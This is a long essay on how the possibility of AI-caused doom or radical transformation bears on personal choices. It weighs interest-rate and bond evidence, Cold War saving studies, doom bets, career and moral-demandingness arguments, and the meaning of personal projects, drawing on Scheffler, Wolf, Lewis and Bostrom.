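Share prices are a worse guide than interest rates, because extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might make them more valuable, so the two effects could cancel out. But interest rates can mislead too. People who become less certain about their future income may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. And if people care mostly about being richer than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less, so only the fear of extinction would raise rates.

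Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. But these bonds have existed for only a few decades and the ten-year periods in the data overlap, so the data include fewer independent cases than they seem to, and none with growth close to 30%.

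When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in January 2023, long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thought the rate was far too low for investors to be expecting 30% growth soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

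By 2 December the ten-year real rate was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Suppose ordinary impatience and growth explain two percentage points of that, as in the Ramsey example, and the fear or hope that money will stop mattering explains the other 0.91. Those 0.91 points a year would imply about a 9% chance of either extreme within ten years, far below the 50% in the saving example.

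That 9% is not a reliable forecast, because other things also move interest rates. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, attributes the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. AI companies can push rates up by borrowing to build data centres even if every lender expects an ordinary future. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. He points out that long-term rates hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, though they should have fallen if AI were behind the rise. One week is not much evidence, but it counts against reading the level of interest rates as a p(doom).

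### Bonds on the day of a new model

A researcher can avoid some of this trouble by looking at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this with the yields on American government bonds. A bond's yield is its yearly return at its current price, so it falls when investors pay more for the bond. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

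Bond yields fell around the AI releases, though they should rise if good news about AI makes doom or paradise seem closer. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using forecasts on Metaculus. Forecasters expected general AI sooner after 17 releases and later after 13, and the drop in yields was concentrated around the 17 that moved the forecasts earlier.

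To test whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 random sets of dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured yields around them. After allowing for the many bonds they tested, chance alone would produce a movement this large about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. Over 30 trading days, the figure is about 13%. The result for the 17 releases that brought timelines forward is stronger, but leaving out two or three well-chosen dates can make it statistically insignificant.

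In a simple model of the economy, the drop means that each release made investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome was less likely. If the whole effect came from extreme outcomes, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of one would have fallen by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points over all 30. That is hard to believe, because their estimate would have had to start at 2.9% or higher, which doesn't fit the low interest rates that Chow and colleagues found in January 2023.

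Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence against that explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same day both become useless in the same futures. If investors had changed only their estimate of how likely those futures were, both prices would have risen by the same proportion. Among longer-term bonds, the ordinary ones rose more, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expectations of inflation.

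Several economists have suggested how good news about AI could lower yields. In Maresca's newer model, the gains go to shareholders, while people who buy safe bonds become poorer or less secure and so save more. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero in this model even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron raise another possibility, that growth from AI would make it easier for the American government to pay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a government default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases.

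In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and answered the question in its title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, since bonds unrelated to AI move when new models come out. Both readings can be partly right, because investors seem to think AI matters to the whole economy but don't react like people who have just become more convinced that money will soon be useless.

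In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren compared openly published models with models that companies keep to themselves. Yields fell around releases of the closed models and rose around releases of the open ones. A theory about doom and paradise alone doesn't obviously predict that difference.

### Savers who feared nuclear war

The Cold War offers some evidence of what ordinary households do when they fear the end of the world, which is hard to infer from bond prices. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%.

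The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that such fears made people save less. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of American saving since the Second World War. One measure was the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves towards midnight when it thinks the danger has grown. Saving tended to be lower when the threat seemed greater. But the threat changed greatly only a few times in those decades, and taxes, pensions and inflation were changing too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of fear on saving.

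Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Private saving was lower in countries where more people thought a world war was likely, even after he controlled for other influences. A 10% increase in the share of people who expected war was associated with a saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

That effect looks too large. If it comes from ten more worried people in every hundred, all with average incomes, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points. Most people don't save that much. Perhaps the survey answers reflect a fear that everyone in the country shares to some degree, or worried countries differ from calm ones in ways Slemrod couldn't measure.

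The third study, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992), is the most useful because it compares individuals, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. This can't prove that fear caused the low saving, since a gloomy or impatient person might both expect war and spend freely.

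Together the studies make it fairly plausible that some people save less when they expect a catastrophe. They are a precedent for only the doom half of the AI case, because people who feared nuclear war didn't also expect that it might make everyone rich. The studies also show what a mistaken fear could cost, since someone who took the 50% chance of war seriously in 1983 and went on saving 33 instead of 50 for the rest of their career would have had a third less to live on in old age.

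### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who sincerely gives doom a 50% chance should still save two-thirds as much as someone who gives it none. Some sceptics infer from the retirement savings of people who fear AI that they don't mean what they say, usually because the sceptics have the arithmetic wrong. The inference is fairer against someone who claims to be 99% sure that everyone will be dead before they retire.

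Nobody can collect their winnings after extinction, so a bet is a less clean test than it seems. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky dealt with this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here in 2030.

For Yudkowsky, this amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he won't have to repay if the world ends. But he wouldn't have to repay a bank in that case either. If he instead spends $100 from savings that earn 2% a year above inflation, and survives, he will be $129 poorer in 2030 rather than $200 poorer. So anyone with savings, or a cheaper source of credit, has no financial reason to accept Caplan's terms, however certain they are of doom. Accepting them may be a good way to make a public point, but turning them down isn't evidence of what a person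 believes.

Betting against the stock market has a different problem. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and makes money if the price has fallen by the time they have to buy them back. But prices might rise until the very end, as they probably would in the bad ending of *AI 2027*, and the losses might bankrupt the short seller before then.

Bets can still work if they pay out while people need money. Anyone who found someone in 2025 to bet against at the LEAP panel's 20% odds on a Millennium Prize Problem would have made $4 for every dollar staked when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Such bets test beliefs about how fast AI will improve, but they can't separate people who expect doom from people who expect paradise. Soares and Musk would presumably have taken the same side.

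Someone who thinks investors underestimate both extremes can also bet that long-term real interest rates will rise. The bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before either extreme happens. If the yield on a 30-year inflation-protected bond with a single payment at the end rose from 2.75% to 3.75%, its price would fall by about 25%, and a short seller would gain roughly that much. But yields have tended to fall when impressive new models come out, so the bet could lose money for a long time even if AI progresses as quickly as the person expects. It could also make money for reasons unrelated to AI if Brooks is right about deficits.

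## How much of a life the threat should claim

A person who is unsure whether money will matter can save some and spend the rest, but a working life is harder to divide. Some people who expect superintelligence soon have devoted most of their working lives to preventing a disaster. Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed an AI researcher he calls Henry, who thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten all of humanity within a few years. Henry had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. He was using a pressurised tent and air filters to build a shelter against engineered germs, for under $10,000 including three years of food.

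### A spilled glass of water

Alex Altair (2022) described a less drastic experiment in *I'm trying out "asteroid mindset"*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 3 June. He called it a personal note and said he wasn't urging anyone to copy him. He had long accepted that AI might end humanity, but had thought it just as plausible that he would die of old age first. After a few months of rapid progress in AI, he no longer thought so.

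He had trouble with motivation. He describes himself as "pathologically content", so he rarely feels driven to change anything unless it needs doing right now. When he spills a glass of water, he immediately fetches paper towels. The same urgency got him through theatre productions and shifts in a busy café, and it helps him file his taxes on time. He attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to care far more about what is immediate than about anything even slightly later.

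Then he picked up *Seveneves*, Neal Stephenson's novel in which the Moon breaks up and people calculate that the debris will make Earth uninhabitable in two years. He found it almost unbearable. He felt sure that in that world he would devote everything he had to the problem. He had never felt that way about AI, because the odds and dates were too uncertain.

A health scare had once given him a similar feeling. He had a swollen lymph node on only one side, and he read that cancer was a possible cause. He never thought cancer even 2% likely, and he soon remembered that he had just had his ears pierced. But for a few minutes he knew what it would be like to believe he was dying. He writes that the feeling depends only on what a person believes, not on whether they will actually die, so a person can feel fine when they are not.

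Altair then wondered whether the asteroid might already be on its way. Astronomers who found a real one would probably be unsure of its size and path for a while, and he thought the situation with AI was much the same. Something was definitely coming and would very likely hit, and it might be large enough to kill everyone but still small enough to divert. He ended by asking himself what he would do right now if that asteroid were coming. When a reader asked for his answer, he said he was trying out independent alignment research.

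This seems like a reasonable response to his problem. But in all his examples, the drive works on jobs that take between a few minutes and a few weeks, and research takes years. The characters in *Seveneves* have two years, while anyone who began sprinting when Altair posted his note has now been going for four and a half years.

Another reader had tried the similar samurai practice of meditating every day on one's death. It produced focus but not the "decision-making aid" the reader lacked, so the focus was merely stressful. This is a serious objection to the asteroid mindset, because nobody knows what to do about superintelligence the way anyone who spills water knows to fetch a towel. A person who feels they must act immediately is more likely to take the first job that looks helpful.

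### A finger and an earthquake

Adam Smith illustrated the gap between feelings and facts in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by imagining a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and go back to his business. But if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he would not sleep that night. One of Altair's readers made a similar point about AI, writing that there would be a massive outcry for more research if people thought AI would probably kill them but leave most others unharmed.

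Many Americans resemble Smith's man. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

AI safety researchers can sound just as calm. In November 2026, Buck Shlegeris gave a chance of maybe 20% that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, whether by killing people, enslaving them, or causing wars and other collateral damage. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) complains that dry qualifiers obscure warnings like this, and that Hubinger gave his own figure of over 10% as if it were "a fun little factoid".

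Smith also asked whether his European would let a hundred million people die to save his finger. Smith thought nobody could be so wicked, because conscience corrects our feelings when they are wrong. So a person who sleeps soundly despite a high p(doom) may still believe that estimate, and may still have a duty to act on it. They can try to work out how much that duty requires without frightening themselves first.

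### Eight lives in expectation

One way to decide how much of a life to spend on the threat is to calculate the expected number of lives saved. About eight billion people are alive, so a person who cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation. A reduction that small seems within anybody's reach, and eight lives are a lot, so it can seem that nearly everyone should give up what they are doing to work on the threat.

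But eight lives are not many for a whole career. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, cites a charity's claim that giving £3,000 a year saves 1.2 lives a year. If so, a donor could save eight lives in under seven years without changing jobs.

Most people also can't cut the risk by as much as one in a billion. Suppose everyone on Earth, working together, could remove a 20% risk of extinction. Each person's equal share of that reduction would be one in 40 billion, which would save a fifth of a life on average. Someone who expects to cut the risk by one in a billion is therefore claiming forty times the average influence. That may be far too modest for a leading AI researcher or a president's adviser, but it can't be true of everybody.

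Other estimates are much higher. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe and calculates that one extra career averts 49 of them. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is about 390,000 lives. The calculation is based on the assumptions that 350 people work in the field and that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. The models are described in a disclaimer as "extremely naive and simple".

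The figure of 49 fits a curve on which each doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk, about 1.2 percentage points. On that curve, the next recruit does only about a sixth as much good as the average member. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* warned against the mistake of dividing the whole field's effect by the number of people in it. Once the field has 10,000 members, a new one averts 1.7 microdooms. That would still be worth about 14,000 lives if the model were right, but even the ideal workforce is only one person in 80,000.

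Nobody knows whether the model is right. The April post's estimates range from a year of work per life saved to five minutes. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, the two differ by a factor of 24,000.

Critics sometimes call such reasoning a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money. People who fear AI often reply that p(doom) isn't tiny. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) shows that this reply fails because what matters is the chance that you make the difference. Suppose God will toss a fair coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. You still shouldn't pay, even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the stranger almost certainly can't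 change the result. One commenter noted that the reply is fairer when a government uses it than when an individual does, because a government could plausibly reduce a high risk by a lot.

The post's author thinks individuals have a good enough chance too, because any reader is at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. But so are billions of other people, and they can't all have much influence. Another commenter's answer is better: small contributions add up. If 10,000 people each cut the risk by one in a million, together they cut it by one percentage point, so it would be foolish for all of them to do nothing because each one's part was tiny.

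*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2023) puts the chance that an engine failure will cause a fatal crash below one in a million per flight, yet most people admire pilots who train for emergencies they will probably never face.

Unlike pilots, who know that their training makes flights safer, people in AI safety may not know whether they are helping or doing harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, warns that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, mostly making it more capable, and so making things worse. Suppose someone has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by one in a billion and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The number of lives they can expect to save falls from eight to 0.8. If the two chances are reversed, they cause 0.8 deaths in expectation, and working harder increases the expected harm.

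So the multiplication gives some people a strong reason to change careers, especially those with rare abilities or access, a specific problem to work on, and a way to tell whether they are making progress. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman may well be one of them. A good nurse who would make a mediocre alignment researcher probably isn't, and her patients would lose good care if she left.

### What large stakes can demand

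But suppose someone could help a great deal and would rather do something else. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, made the classic case that they have no right to refuse, writing about refugees starving in East Bengal. The weaker form of his principle is that people who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do it. Anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. He argued that it makes no difference if the child is ten thousand miles away or if a million other people could help and don't. He concluded that, in the world as it is, we ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, though he allowed that people who wear themselves out get less done.

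The rescuer at the pond can see how to save the child. Singer thought expert observers in Bengal gave distant donors almost the same assurance about how to help, but no expert can give it to someone taking up AI safety. Singer also accepted that people owe less when they know others are already giving, since there is less left to do. By the same reasoning, the duty to work on AI safety should weaken as more people join.

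How much the weaker principle demands depends on what counts as morally significant. If a marriage, a vocation or time with one's children counts, people can keep all of these and would mainly give up luxuries. Singer himself preferred a stronger version, on which people should keep giving until they would lose something comparable to what they prevent. Almost nothing in a private life is comparable to the deaths of eight billion people.

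Bernard Williams objected in 1973 that this kind of reasoning destroys a person's integrity, meaning roughly that their actions no longer come from their own convictions. In his example, George is a chemist who badly needs work but opposes chemical weapons. He can have a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he turns it down, a keener man will take it and push the research along faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this treated George's deepest commitments as one more consideration to weigh, and required him to be ready to drop them whenever the others outweighed them.

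A worried researcher at an AI company is in almost exactly George's position, and Williams's argument can explain how Coxon could reasonably leave and Hubinger could reasonably stay. But the argument doesn't limit what large stakes can override. In Williams's other well-known example, a man called Jim can save nineteen prisoners only by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

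In *Moral Saints*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) questions whether anyone should want to do as much good as possible. She defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. Her first criticism, as Sider explains in *Wolf on Moral Saints*, is that having all the moral virtues to an extreme degree tends to crowd out the nonmoral ones. Someone who spends every hour feeding the hungry has no time to read novels or play the oboe. Adams (1984) replies in *Saints* that actual saints, such as Francis of Assisi, were rarely dull and had joys that only saints can know.

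Even if Wolf is right that devoting a whole life to morality leaves too little room for interests such as playing the oboe, people can set those interests aside for a while. A two-year emergency like the one in *Seveneves* would crowd out very little and wouldn't make anyone's life dull. Her criticism gets stronger the longer the emergency lasts, so it is harder to set aside in the case of AI, where nobody knows the date of the threat.

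Samuel Scheffler proposed in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give their own interests extra weight, say M times the weight they give a stranger's. Suppose M is 1,000, and leaving a beloved career would be as bad for someone as losing a tenth of a life. They may refuse to leave unless it would save more than 100 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight of the people alive now, in expectation, so they may stay. But suppose the future would contain a thousand times as many people as are alive now, and they count equally. The same cut would then save about 8,000 lives in expectation, and the person would have to leave the career.

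*Moral demands and the far future* (Mogensen, 2020) raises this difficulty for the whole debate. Philosophers had assumed that utilitarianism mainly demands help for the very poor, but it seems to put improving the far future first. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, much of what philosophers have said to limit moral demands then fails. In the example, the person could keep their permission to refuse the sacrifice only if M were at least 80,000, but then they could also refuse it when it would certainly save thousands of people alive today.

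Another way to avoid the demands of the far future is to give our own interests more weight because future people will probably be richer. But according to the summary, a dislike of inequality strong enough to cancel those demands would oblige everyone now to give away most of what they have to help poorer people by tiny amounts.

An obligation can be real and still demand a lot of us. So people reason poorly when they conclude, as *Care and demandingness* describes, that future generations must matter less because otherwise we would have to sacrifice too much for them. But a person about to give up a career or a marriage can reasonably ask for better evidence than a guessed probability multiplied by a guessed number of future people.

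### Carrying on

Mowshowitz thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value if people build it soon without solving some extremely hard problems. He mostly advises people to carry on as before. He writes that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone who thinks doom is near and likely.

A normal future might still happen, and people who aren't ready for it will be anxious now. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or perhaps a month, but he thinks it soon feels empty. People who have made choices they can't undo also find it hard to admit they were wrong. Anyone who wants to help should stay sane, healthy and solvent in case they get a real chance later. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage and favours having children. He would reconsider the advice about children only for a handful of people unusually well placed to work on the problem, and he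 tells his readers they aren't among them.

When he wrote this, the most extreme forecasts he had seen gave a high chance of doom within a decade, which is long enough for a person to face the consequences of reckless choices. Shlegeris's forecast covers a single year, but it leaves an 80% chance that life will still be normal when the year ends.

Some people seem to find carrying on easy. In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, an article for Asterisk magazine, Ozy Brennan interviews people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. Matthew Gray, who has multiple sclerosis, said he was born with one terminal condition, ageing, and that AI was his third. Brennan objected that it would be upsetting to have five years left instead of the 47 in an actuarial table. The interviewees answered that a car accident or cancer could have killed Brennan at any time, so AI only worsened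 a problem Brennan had been coping with all along. But AI could worsen it a great deal, since a 50% chance of dying in five years instead of 47 takes 21 years off a person's life expectancy.

Velcro City's *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* is a furious reply to the article. It quotes one interviewee who recommends the good whiskey and another who would "prefer to die fighting", meaning he would stay in his job as an operations manager. The blogger thinks these people are acting out a fear they don't feel, because frightened people do uncomfortable things, as residents do when they turn up at town-hall meetings to stop data centres.

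The whiskey does cost money, and this sort of calm is easier for people who are well paid. But residents go to the meeting because they have a good chance of stopping the data centre, and no comparable meeting would stop superintelligence. Henry has made himself very uncomfortable, which is some evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that giving up dating has made anyone safer.

People who carry on also have to decide how much to think about the danger. Ruby, a LessWrong writer who gives humanity perhaps a 3% or 5% chance, refuses to cope by ignoring it. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares his situation to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everyone he loves has it, including his infant daughter. He advises letting the bad feelings come without fighting them, because people can tolerate almost any emotion and can enjoy a meal while sad. He divides what people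 do into harvesting, which is enjoying something now, and sowing, which is preparing for later. He argues that even someone who cares mainly about the future needs to harvest, since people who get no sleep, play or time with friends don't work well.

Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, defends putting the threat out of mind. She works on the assumption that the world may change completely within a few years, but she tries not to live by it, and she admits that this is a form of denial. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward with them to decades of marriage, because that is what being happy for them means. She also fears that people who keep the forecast in mind will start to pity everyone else, like swimmers who can't see the tsunami coming, and she adds that the pity would be even worse if the forecast proved wrong.

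Sarah and Ruby disagree about what to think, but would probably spend a free Saturday in much the same way. A person could use Sarah's method to avoid ever doing anything, but it is safe for her because she faces the problem at work. Someone whose job has nothing to do with AI might need to set aside an hour now and then to write to a politician or decide about donations. Ruby expects to think about the danger more than is good for him, and accepts that because he believes nearly everyone else thinks about it too little.

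### Advice that depends on the odds

Advice to sleep, see friends and avoid burning out hardly depends on p(doom), since people get most of the benefit within days or weeks. Mowshowitz's advice about what to tell children hardly depends on it either. He wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but he sees no use in telling a child that they may not get to grow up.

The odds matter more when the harm or benefit of a choice comes late. The writer who introduced a Chinese translation of Price's article repeats a story that some young AI researchers in Silicon Valley have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer within a few years. As with retirement saving, the decision depends on the chance of an ordinary future, with neither doom nor paradise. If smoking gives someone 1 unit of pleasure and would do them 10 units of harm in an ordinary future, it makes sense only if they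 are more than 90% sure that the future won't be ordinary.

Mowshowitz favors having children whatever the odds, because he would rather exist for a while than never exist. People who share that view needn't wait for a better forecast before having children. Others may think it wrong to have a child who will probably die young. For them, the odds matter a great deal, and so does whether the child would have good years first.

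Ruby suggests working hardest against the danger in the middle of an S-shaped curve of hope, where effort has the most effect, and playing more at the bottom, where it has little. On the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, the effect of a little more effort is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of doom. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and about 0.01 when it is either 99% or 1%. So if the curve is roughly right, a person whose p(doom) rises from 50% to 99% has about 1/25 as much reason to give up their evenings to the problem.

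## What personal projects are worth if the future may end or be transformed

Someone who takes those evenings back still has to decide what to do with them. They might learn the cello, write a novel, retrain as a surgeon or have a child. Some of these would be worth doing even if everyone died in five years, or if machines soon did everything better than people, but others might not be.

### Thirty days after your death

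Samuel Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) asks how much of what people care about depends on others outliving them. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death, since he doesn't believe that people live on after they die. Scheffler, the philosopher who argued that people may give their own interests extra weight, first presented this work as lectures at Berkeley and later expanded it into a book, *Death and the Afterlife*.

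Suppose you will live a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks that even though the asteroid can't hurt you, you would be dismayed, and much of what you do would come to seem pointless. His clearest example is a cancer researcher. A cure may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. The same goes for a lot of science, political reform and building. Novelists and historians would lose their future readers, and fewer people would want children.

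The researcher already expects to die before anyone finds the cure, and this doesn't discourage her. So her work can still have a point after she dies, but only if other people survive.

Part of the horror is that the asteroid would kill the people you love. Scheffler removes that part by borrowing the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no baby has been born for twenty-five years. James imagines people so listless that they lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens porn shops to revive it. Scheffler finds the general picture plausible. He is less sure that immediate pleasures would lose their value than that cancer research would, but he thinks a good meal or a good novel might mean less to people who knew they were the last.

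Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and we don't treat this as a catastrophe. The infertile world differs only in that no new people are born. If that difference makes it a catastrophe, Scheffler argues, then in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we can go on caring about things when we know we will die but not when we know humanity will die out. Even very private ambitions depend on the assumption that human life will continue. He thinks people therefore have a reason to protect future generations that is separate from duty, which is that they need those generations to exist.

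In a footnote, he asks whether it would help if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared just as humans died out. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like, but doubts it would seem as good as our own survival. Anyone who hopes to find comfort in AI successors would have to disagree with him.

### Whether people would snap out of it

Susan Wolf, one of four philosophers who reply to Scheffler in *Death and the Afterlife*, agrees that people would be badly shaken and probably unhappy. But according to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sees no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still make beautiful things and learn, and they could still look after one another, since frightened people need comfort whether or not anyone will be alive in a hundred years.

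Wolf's argument draws on Alvy Singer, the nine-year-old in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks this is funny because the end is billions of years away, and he thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death. Wolf argues instead that if a certain end in billions of years is no excuse for skipping homework, an end in eighty years shouldn't be one either. Scheffler suggests that people can't grasp billions of years, but in his printed reply, quoted in a 2015 review by Berel Dov Lerner, he admits that he has no solution to the problem.

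Alvy's problem is easy to solve for cancer research. A cure does a great deal of good if it helps people for a thousand years before they all die out, but very little if it helps them for only thirty days. The problem is harder for activities that gain nothing from the extra years, such as reading a novel for pleasure.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman imagines Alice carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. While she is working, she learns that everyone has become infertile. The same people will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much as they would have otherwise, so Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to value it less. Scheffler could reply that she is contributing to a tradition of sculpture that is about to end, and Timmerman accepts that reasonable people disagree about whether this matters. But he says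 most people choose jobs and hobbies mainly for the sake of people already alive. If he is right, most people would still have plenty worth doing in a doomed world.

Harry Frankfurt thinks music and friendship would keep their value too, and that even research can be worth doing for its own sake. He and Wolf also object to Scheffler's claim that our reactions reveal the limits of our egoism, because someone whose life would be ruined by the end of humanity has a selfish reason to want humanity to go on. Scheffler answered that the word "egoism" matters little to his argument, according to Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*. He had already said in his lectures that his point was more about our dependence on humanity's survival than about altruism.

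The Boston Review essay also questions whether strangers matter more to us than the people we love. It proposes a fairer test, in which everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can save them, but then humanity will end once they have all died of old age. Many of us would surely be tempted to save them, even though humanity's future contains far more people. The reviewer tries to even up the numbers with a more elaborate case, then admits he doesn't know what he would choose.

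As Lerner complains, Scheffler cites no psychological research, so his account of how people would react is a guess. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, Scheffler says we could learn something about what we care about from such reactions even if they were mistaken, and that he thinks they would be justified in many cases. The calm people Ozy Brennan interviewed are only weak evidence for Wolf's view, because someone can expect superintelligence soon without being certain that everyone will die.

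Scheffler's asteroid is certain to come, but extinction from AI is not. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance should discount the long-term benefits of cancer research by about a fifth, which is hardly a reason for despair. AI could also be worse than his asteroid, because it might kill people before they have lived a normal lifespan.

### Darts and the atomic bomb

C. S. Lewis (1948), in *On Living in an Atomic Age*, told people frightened of nuclear war to live as they would have when plague came to London almost every year. He reminded them that even before the bomb was invented, they were all going to die, many of them painfully. If the bomb came, he wanted them to be working, reading, bathing the children, or "chatting to our friends over a pint and a game of darts".

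The person who posted the essay on LessWrong recommends this opening to people who worry about AI, but not the supernatural argument that follows. In that argument, Lewis raises much the same objection that Scheffler would, that the bomb might end civilisation and not just kill the people now alive. Lewis replies that civilisation was always going to end, because the suns will run down, and the bomb could only make it end sooner. He says people on a sinking ship would still want to know that the boiler might blow up, but they would be less desperate than passengers who had imagined they would arrive somewhere.

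Lewis sees no deep difference between an end in fifty years and an end in billions, while Scheffler thinks ordinary life depends on that difference. Wolf is closer to Lewis, but unlike him she finds the distant end harmless. Lewis thinks that if nature is all there is, nobody can keep taking love or music seriously while remembering that both are accidents of atoms. On that assumption, Alvy is right to be depressed. Lewis avoids this despair by concluding that human beings are spirits from outside nature. Scheffler points out that people who don't believe in a personal afterlife manage quite well, so long as they expect humanity to carry on.

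A nonbeliever can still take Lewis's advice, for Wolf's reasons rather than his. A clean, happy child is a good thing in any universe. Lewis's indifference to when civilisation ends is much harder to accept, since a civilisation that lasts a million years has room for far more such children than one that ends next week. Lewis also says, and Acemoglu would agree, that we should never put survival first, even the survival of our species, and that survival is worth having only by honourable and merciful means.

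Lewis chose his examples well, because most of the activities he lists give their rewards within a few hours, and Scheffler's argument threatens such activities least. But examples like darts and bathing the children don't help a student decide whether to begin ten years of medical training.

### A world with nothing left to do

Humanity's survival may not be enough to give people's projects a point. Scheffler conceded that things might be different if our successors were thoroughly depraved, and the Boston Review essay describes a hypothetical future in which people do nothing but take part in reality shows. A much nicer future could also make some projects pointless. If an AI cured cancer overnight, the cancer researcher would be delighted, but she would need something else to do.

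Nick Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* considers an extreme version of this problem. He imagines a "solved world", where technology is about as good as it can get and society is well run. Jobs disappear, and so do the reasons for many leisure activities. Nobody needs to exercise if a drug keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge into their brain. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, to distinguish it from mere unemployment.

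He thinks life in such a world could still be excellent. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could set goals that rule out shortcuts, such as climbing a mountain rather than taking a helicopter to the top. They could also do things that others want from them in particular. For example, a bride may want to hear her father's wedding speech even if a machine could write a funnier one.

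In a short 2023 post, "The other side of the tidal wave", Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, put the chance of extinction at perhaps 10–20%. She was more distressed than that figure would suggest, because much of what she likes seemed to end even in the futures where people survive. She mentioned writing, explaining things, taking pride in skills, and friendships in which people are useful to each other. She didn't trust that what replaced them would be good, or that the change could be reversed.

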